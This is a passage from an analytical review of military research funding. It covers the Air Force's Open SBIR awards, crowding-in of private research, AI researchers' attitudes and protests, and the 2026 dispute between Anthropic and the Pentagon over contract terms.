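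The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The gap between the two kinds of award in later military contracts is 20 percentage points, but the margin of error puts it anywhere from about 1 to 39. In the March 2023 version of the paper, Howell and colleagues used a broader sample and estimated the effect of an Open award on venture capital at 6 points, half the later figure. They now describe this effect as 178 percent of the average, but it is about 130 percent of the 9.2 percent average in their own results. About half of the gap in patents comes from Conventional winners patenting less, so not all of it should be credited to the Open competitions.

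Howell and colleagues treat a later military contract as a sign that the military adopted a company's technology. But the measure counts any Defense Department contract above $50,000 outside SBIR, whether or not it involves the same technology. It would also probably miss technology that a company sold as a subcontractor to a firm such as Lockheed Martin. Makers of parts and coatings are especially likely to sell that way, so the measure may be somewhat biased against Conventional winners.

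Venture capital is an equally loose measure of civilian benefit. Anduril, the sponsor of the AI Grand Prix, won its first government contract in an Open competition in 2019 and had at least $756 million in military contracts by 2023. The study counts investment in a company like that as commercial innovation, although the company makes weapons. Anduril was also young, ambitious and already backed by investors, so it might well have grown as fast without the Air Force's $50,000.

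### Why the Open awards did better

One explanation is that the Open competitions attracted different companies. They did attract more start-ups. About 10 percent of Open applicants already had venture capital, compared with 2 percent of Conventional applicants. More of them came from the San Francisco Bay Area, Boston or New York, and fewer had held a military contract.

Howell and colleagues give reasons to think this is only part of the explanation. Their results barely changed when they adjusted for each company's age, size and type of technology. Among 507 companies that had applied to Conventional competitions and later tried an Open one, winning an Open award raised the chance of a military contract by about 16 percentage points. The effect on venture capital was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment.

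The third test is the most interesting because it stays within the Conventional program. The researchers used software to compare the wording of all the proposals for each topic, and they treated topics with more varied proposals as broader. "Landing Gear Fatigue Model K Modification" was among the narrowest, and a wearable device for detecting chemical hazards was among the broadest. The effect of winning on later patents was about 7 points higher in the broadest third of topics than in the rest. Hidden differences between the companies could still matter, and under the researchers' most pessimistic assumptions they would account for about half of the gap in contracts and venture capital.

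The researchers think this is because the Air Force doesn't know about all the technology it could use. A company that already sells to civilians can point out a military use that no official had thought of. The company can then show investors a small contract as evidence that a very large customer is interested. If this is right, the effect should be bigger for companies outside the defense industry, and it was. Among companies that the investment database Pitchbook doesn't classify as aerospace or defense firms, the gap between Open and Conventional awards in later military contracts was 16 points, compared with 9 in the equivalent full sample.

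A second reform complicates the venture capital result. In later Open competitions, the Air Force offered to match private money that a company raised before Phase 2, which gave investors a separate reason to invest. Howell and colleagues say that winning attracted venture capital even without the offer. But in their appendix, the estimated effect in competitions without matching is 7.4 points, which is not statistically significant.

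The Small Business Technology Council (SBTC), which defends the traditional program, disputed the evidence when the Air Force asked for its opinion. SBTC (2022) put the cost of the Open experiment at a billion dollars over three years and objected that the research did not compare it with the "successful traditional SBIR program". Later versions of the paper make that comparison. A better objection is that the Air Force sometimes needs a specific product, such as a new paint, and the company that supplies it may have no reason to patent it or seek investors. Among the researchers, Jason Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Sabrina Howell was an unpaid adviser to the Defense Department for the project. These ties gave them access to the scores, and the cutoff method leaves limited room for bias.

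Officials moved to expand Open competitions before the debate over them was settled. The Air Force planned to put 80 percent of its SBIR budget into them, and in 2022 Congress required every part of the Defense Department with an SBIR program to hold at least one a year.

### Does defense money displace private research?

Howell and colleagues measured the effect on individual companies. Military spending could still harm civilian research overall if it drew away engineers that other companies needed, which economists call crowding out. The opposite, crowding in, happens when public money leads companies to spend more of their own.

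Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (*The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, 2025) tested this with data on industries in many richer countries and on individual French companies. Governments, like contest sponsors, tend to back what is already growing, so the researchers used changes in defense research spending that they could predict without looking at how an industry was doing. For instance, when a country rearms, its aerospace industry will get more research money than its food industry, whatever the prospects of either.

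Moretti and colleagues found that a 10 percent rise in government research funding led, on average, to a 5 to 6 percent rise in privately funded research in the same industry or company. If the government spends $20 million on research in an industry and companies spend $80 million, an extra $2 million of public money would bring in another $4 million to $4.8 million of private money. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries, and productivity improved. ITIF (2019), a Washington research institute, reported an earlier estimate of 4.3 percent from a November 2019 draft. Both figures suggest that public research funding crowds in private funding.

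This is good evidence that defense money enlarges research, which fits historians' findings about physics after 1945, but it is weaker evidence about which topics grow. *The Green Peace Dividend* (2024), a study of military spending in general, reports that total patents appear to rise with a country's military spending, but patents on climate technology seem to lose out. The estimates are noisy, and in a smaller group of NATO countries the effect on total patents may be negative. Still, a field can gain money overall while some of its civilian topics shrink, and a study of the field's total spending would not detect this.

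### Awards outside defense

The nearest civilian comparison is the Energy Department's part of the same small-business program. Howell and colleagues recount that Howell's 2017 study of its awards found strong positive effects from the small first-phase grants, mostly among companies new to the program, and no measurable effect from the larger second-phase grants. The Energy Department's topics were broad, such as "Rare Earth Elements and Critical Minerals". In 2019, about half of its awards went to companies that had not won in the previous three years, compared with a quarter at the Defense Department. Breadth and newcomers seem to matter in both departments, so military sponsorship is probably not why the Conventional awards had so little effect.

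The Energy Department pays its grants in advance, and the Air Force pays as a company completes agreed steps. None of these awards is a prize, so the results don't carry over directly to the desert races. Prizes also normally require the sponsor to define the goal in advance, as the Conventional topics did. In a theoretical comparison of cash prizes and follow-on contracts, Che, Iossa and Rey (2021) conclude that contracts are the better reward when the idea comes from the company. The Pentagon's recent contests have moved toward contracts, though the Pentagon itself specified the drones it wanted.

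### AI, openness and safety

Probably few of the Air Force's applicants were doing AI research. Howell and colleagues sorted the proposals into 25 groups by their vocabulary, and none is recognizably about AI. Some groups center on words such as "algorithm", "software" and "image", but many more are about materials, coatings, lasers and aircraft. The applicants were also small companies, whereas university laboratories dominated the speech tests and the vehicle races. The method compares one company with another, so it can't detect a change in a whole field, and most of the earlier cases also lack a comparison that could.

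Neither research team measured openness or safety culture. A patent discloses an invention but also lets the owner stop others from using it, and a company can raise venture capital without publishing anything. Howell and colleagues did not record whether winners released code, reported accidents or kept to any safety rule after the contract ended. Researchers could use the same method to check whether narrow winners publish less than narrow losers, but they would need the Air Force's permission to see the losers' names and all the scores, which it never makes public.

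## Researchers and companies that accept or refuse military work

The Air Force study compared companies that won awards with companies that applied and lost, so it doesn't cover those that refused to apply. Most evidence about refusal comes from protests, surveys and companies' published terms. Anyone who wants to refuse also has to work out which research is military, and the Pentagon's own calls for proposals make that harder.

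### What the funding calls ask for

Widder and colleagues collected grant calls from grants.gov, the US government's public database of grant opportunities. They downloaded 46,175 calls and kept the 9,292 that came from the Defense Department. Then they dropped every file that wasn't a PDF, mostly instructions, templates and budget forms, which left 7,187 documents.

There were too many calls to read closely, so the researchers used software to choose among them. They searched for keywords with a search engine and used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 topics by vocabulary. They also used software to group calls with nearly identical titles, which revealed the funding programs that the department reissues year after year. They read three of these series, all labeled basic research, to see how they changed over time. One pays teams from several disciplines, another is the Vannevar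 Bush Faculty Fellowship, and the third, Minerva, pays for social science.

The 2024 fellowship call is for "blue sky" research with no particular product in mind, but the work must relate to long-term national security needs. The fellowship's neuroscience topic kept the same label while its aims changed. In 2016 it included brain-machine links to help people recover from traumatic brain injury, while in later versions the links were meant to connect soldiers with AI systems. A neuroscientist could propose much the same experiment under either version, so the label is a poor guide to where the work may lead.

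Widder and colleagues also found a recurring argument they call "one small problem". In a call for proposals, the funder praises a method, points out that it fails under realistic conditions, and offers money to fix the problem. In 2011 the problem was that game theory described "emotionless geniuses" instead of ordinary people. In 2021 it was that reinforcement learning had mastered chess and Go but might not work on practical problems. In 2010 DARPA asked for a camera that could recognize actions, such as a person leaving a building, and report them from an unmanned vehicle. In 2022 it was paying for similar analysis of images and video, this time with a human analyst working alongside the machine.

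The department's view of deep learning changed quickly. In funding calls from 2017 and 2018, it criticized the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, and several calls barred applicants from using the technique. In its 2024 fellowship call, the department was promoting AI in mathematics, neuroscience and materials science, although Widder and colleagues saw few public military successes to justify the change.

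Widder and colleagues are persuasive about how the department describes research, but praising a field and then naming "one small problem" may not be specific to the military. Almost any funder does this. Widder and colleagues did not compare the calls with those of a civilian agency such as the National Science Foundation, so they can't show that the pattern is more common in defense. The defense calls are distinctive in how often the missing piece is battlefield performance.

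They also selected the calls for relevance and present the results as indicative, so the examples can't show how common such language is. They acknowledge that a study of the awards would go deeper, since a call shows only what an agency hoped to fund. A database of grants also largely misses prize contests, whose entrants often receive no grant.

### The case for open, loosely directed money

Defenders of military funding for basic research point out that it pays for work with no immediate commercial value and usually lets the researchers publish it. Anyone can then use the results, including people who would never work for an army. A respondent to a survey of AI professionals named the internet, GPS and Kalman filters, a method of estimating position from noisy measurements, as products of such funding. The internet's history supports this, since ARPA gave its researchers money, a loose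 goal and freedom to publish.

One detail of Widder's paper also helps the defenders. Sireesh Gururaja, one of its three authors, acknowledges that the military partly funds his work, though not this project. That funding didn't stop him from publishing a severe criticism of such funding.

Critics reply that freedom to publish protects researchers but not the people weapons are used on. Widder and colleagues argue that calling research "basic" lets researchers avoid the moral question. Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science has distinguished weapons research from other research, and it counted an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher as non-weapons work because the university had not mounted a weapon on it.

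Armies can read papers that civilian agencies paid for, so refusing military money doesn't keep results from the military. A better reason to refuse it, or to limit its share, is to avoid dependence. A laboratory that pays most of its students from defense grants will find it hard to turn down a funding call it dislikes. The case for accepting military money is therefore strongest when a laboratory has many other funders.

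### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 KAIST, the South Korean university that had won DARPA's rescue robot finals, opened a research center on AI and defense with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. In April more than 50 researchers from 30 countries announced that they would stop collaborating with any part of the university. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, organized the boycott. The researchers wanted KAIST's president to promise that the center would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

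The president, Sung-Chul Shin, made the promise almost immediately. He said the center would work on logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training, and the organizers called off the boycott within days.

The KAIST boycott worked quickly because its demand was narrow and easy to meet, and because it threatened the academic collaboration every university needs. The boycotters had not asked KAIST to close the center or break with Hanwha. The boycott is good evidence that academic pressure can produce a public commitment. It doesn't show how well KAIST kept that commitment, because nobody agreed on a definition of "meaningful human control" or arranged for an outsider to check.

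### Google's weapons clause

That same spring, Google employees were protesting against the company's 18-month contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for detecting objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 of them signed a petition, and several resigned. In June 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract, and it published AI principles that included a promise not to build weapons or other technology whose main purpose was to injure people. It said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

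The Pentagon carried on with Maven, and Widder and colleagues report that it is now a central project for the data company Palantir. In October 2018, Google dropped out of the bidding for a huge Pentagon cloud computing contract, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. Some Microsoft employees asked their company to drop out too, but it stayed in and won the contract.

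Google's restraint then weakened in stages. In December 2022, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle each won a share of the cloud program that replaced the canceled contract. In February 2025, Google deleted the weapons clause, along with a similar promise about surveillance. Its executives cited global competition in AI and said that democracies should lead. The new principles commit the company to human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but don't rule out any kind of weapon.

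The protest therefore ended Google's part in one project and led to a written rule that lasted more than six years. Google had written the rule alone, so it could delete it without anyone else's consent. Researchers can't separate the effect of the protest from the effect of the market, because Google's interest in government work grew over the same period.

### What researchers say they would refuse

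Three surveys asked different groups of technical staff about military AI. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Aiken, Kagan and Page surveyed AI staff at American companies for CSET, the Georgetown research center (*“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, 2020). The RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, surveyed software engineers in 2021, and CSET later compared its results with RAND's.

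| Survey | Responses | Response rate | A main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 17% | 58% strongly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 6% strongly opposed military logistics work |
| Aiken and colleagues, 2020 | 160 | 4% | 38% felt positive and about 40% neutral about AI projects with Pentagon funding |
| RAND, 2021 | 1,178 | 1.1% | 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised |

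The survey results are more consistent with one another than headlines about a rift between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon suggest. Most respondents objected to particular uses, above all machines that kill without supervision, but accepted a good deal of other military work. People with strong feelings for or against military work may have been more or less likely than others to respond. Aiken and colleagues slightly eased this concern by finding that removing references to defense from the invitation made no visible difference to the response rate.

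The researchers also ran an experiment in which each respondent read about an invented Pentagon contract that their employer might bid for, with the contract's purpose varied. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 18 (86 percent) were willing to work on it, compared with 8 of the 19 (42 percent) who read about augmented reality headsets for American soldiers in combat. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but its size is uncertain because the groups were so small. The projects also differed in more than purpose, since some respondents may have found weather more interesting than headsets.

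In Zhang's survey, 31 percent of researchers said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. At Google, fewer than 5 percent of employees signed the Maven petition, and only a handful of those left. The cases aren't equivalent, because Maven analyzed footage and did not fire weapons, but they suggest that far fewer people would resign than say they would.

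People can also refuse without protesting. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a survey of computer science students looking for jobs in Canada and the United States, offered four positions on military work, ranging from no concern, through avoiding teams that serve the military directly or indirectly, to refusing any company with military contracts. A student who avoids only the team does not change the company's military business, because somebody else will take the job. The Google petitioners wanted to change the whole company's policy, which takes many people acting at once.

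There is less evidence about companies than about individuals. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) notes that some AI companies cite the ethical concerns of staff or investors as a reason to avoid defense contracts. Apart from case studies, it found only one contemporary study of how much such concerns affect companies' willingness to take them.

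### Rules for military money in research

Some reformers have proposed rules requiring researchers to disclose military funding. Others want universities to treat it with the same suspicion as corporate money, and a few would keep military work out of conferences.

Since 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has required accepted papers to disclose their funding and their authors' competing interests. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) ask universities to improve ethics oversight and transparency for military-funded AI research. They also want universities and companies to declare publicly how much overlap with autonomous weapons research they will accept.

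Military funding is only partly comparable to industry funding. Readers need to know when a drug company paid for a trial, because the company wants a particular result. A defense agency usually has little stake in whether an algorithm scores 91 or 93 percent, but it influences research by choosing the problem. The agency's name at the end of a paper doesn't reveal that influence. A better rule would have authors name the specific funding call, so that readers could look up what the sponsor wanted.

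Most disclosure rules would not cover competitions. A team that enters a prize competition at its own expense has no grant to report, even if the competition determined what the team worked on for two years. A rule meant to show military influence would have to cover competition entries and prize money as well as grants.

The effects of banning military work from conferences depend on how the ban defines it. NeurIPS's code of ethics excludes research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. An author can get around this rule by describing a targeting method as object detection, but the rule doesn't exclude ordinary research because of who funded it. A ban based on funding rather than purpose would be easier to enforce but much cruder. At a university as dependent on defense money as Carnegie Mellon, it would shut out a large part of the faculty, including people whose subjects are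 of little military interest. It would also push the excluded work into closed military meetings.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticize autonomous weapons but oppose broad restrictions on AI research. They expect governments to censor civilian research and limit international collaboration as these weapons become more important. They therefore want regulators to control explicit weapons research and military datasets but leave basic AI research alone. A conference ban would add to the isolation they fear, so the purpose test with fuller disclosure seems better.

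Researchers might accept some review of their work for possible harm before publication. In Zhang's survey, 59 percent supported it, though most also favored sharing all aspects of research openly.

### Anthropic's refusal

AI companies now sell finished models that customers can use for thousands of purposes, so those that refuse military work do so in their terms of use. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policy. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

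According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court's account, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on February 26.

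In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic's model, Claude, already did intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations for the department. The company objected to two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and argued that the law had not caught up with AI, which can assemble records that are legal to buy into a picture of a person's whole life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered current models too unreliable, but he thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense and offered to work with the department on making them reliable.

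Anthropic was therefore refusing much less than the Maven petitioners had wanted Google to refuse. Amodei also agreed that the department may choose its own contractors. The dispute shifted to what the government may do to a company that declines its terms. Amodei wrote that officials had threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits. He pointed out that the first threat implied the company was dangerous and the second implied it was essential.

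Hegseth applied the label on March 3, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the two court rulings that followed. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of the two designations and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was issued under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation.

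That worry is reasonable for a model built into a weapon or a command system. It is a less convincing reason to punish a company for refusing the two uses it had openly excluded, since a buyer who knows the limits can plan around them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to reconsider. In late November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

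### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon a day after Anthropic's refusal. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three uses the company will not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two are close to Anthropic's. But the contract allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", and its wording on weapons bars the system from directing them on its own only where a law, a regulation or the department's own policy "requires human control".

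OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the model. It runs the model on its own cloud service with its own safety filters and keeps staff with security clearances involved. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the weapon itself. Cloud-only access is a real obstacle to using the model in a drone that has lost its radio link, but a weaker one for a system that picks targets from a distant data center and sends the coordinates to a weapon.

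On March 2, OpenAI strengthened the surveillance terms to rule out deliberate tracking of Americans, including with data the government buys. The department confirmed that agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's original claim about surveillance misleading at best, and The Intercept (2026) objected that the public had no proof of the limits. OpenAI can watch how people use its cloud service, so it is in a better position to enforce its terms than a company that hands over a copy of its model, but outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of what it sees.

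Staff at rival companies supported Anthropic. The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI* reports that within days 691 Google employees and 96 OpenAI employees had signed an open letter urging their leaders to refuse the same demands. In April, eight years after a petition had ended a much smaller contract, Google nonetheless agreed to supply its Gemini models to classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

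The Pentagon has still had other suppliers after each refusal since 2018. A company that refuses alone changes its own conduct and may lose a great deal of business, as Anthropic says it has, but it can still affect the terms that other companies negotiate. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company and told officials that Anthropic should not carry the label.

### Do contests soften refusal?

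A contest might attract people who would turn down a military contract, because it is voluntary and short and can look more like a sport than a weapons program. A contract commits a whole company, including employees who never agreed to it, and the Maven protest came from employees of such a company. People who object to a contest can stay away, so there may be nobody inside it to protest.

The Pentagon's $100 million contest for voice-directed drone swarms gives the best recent comparison of how companies respond to military contests and contracts, because Google, Anthropic and OpenAI faced decisions about both within months. Google left the contest after an ethics review and then signed a much broader classified agreement. Anthropic entered the contest while resisting the Pentagon's contract terms. OpenAI took part through two defense companies and also signed a contract.

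Google found the contract easier to accept than the contest, the opposite of what would be expected if contests softened refusal. Its reviewers probably cared that the contest was for directing drone swarms, while the contract was for general use. Anthropic's choices were consistent because it did not oppose military work as such. Its proposal was to translate commands and left out targeting, so it broke neither of the company's two rules. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's part similarly excluded operating the swarm and choosing targets.

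A cautious company may therefore find it easier to enter a contest, where it can offer one component and state its limits in the proposal, than to accept "any lawful use" terms, which require it to give up those limits in advance. This advantage comes more from the narrow task than from the prize, and an ordinary contract could be just as narrow. Three companies are also a very small sample, and much of what outsiders know about their decisions comes from unnamed sources.

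When the CSET survey asked respondents to choose the drawbacks of Pentagon projects from a list, those who felt negative about such work overwhelmingly picked discomfort with how the department would use it. Those who felt positive were more likely to pick practical problems such as security clearances. Prize contests remove much of the paperwork and usually need no clearance, so they should appeal most to people who were already willing to do defense work. Only 17 respondents to this question felt negative, but the pattern fits DARPA's experience of attracting newcomers, most of whom had never been asked to do defense work and so had never refused it.

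Contests could still change people's views more slowly. Respondents who had worked on Pentagon projects felt more positive about them than those who hadn't. The experience may have made them more comfortable, or people who were already comfortable may have taken the jobs. CSET's experiment varied the purpose of an invented project and kept the contract the same. Nobody appears to have offered the same project to some people as a prize contest and to others as a contract, which would be a cheap and fairly direct test of whether the format matters.
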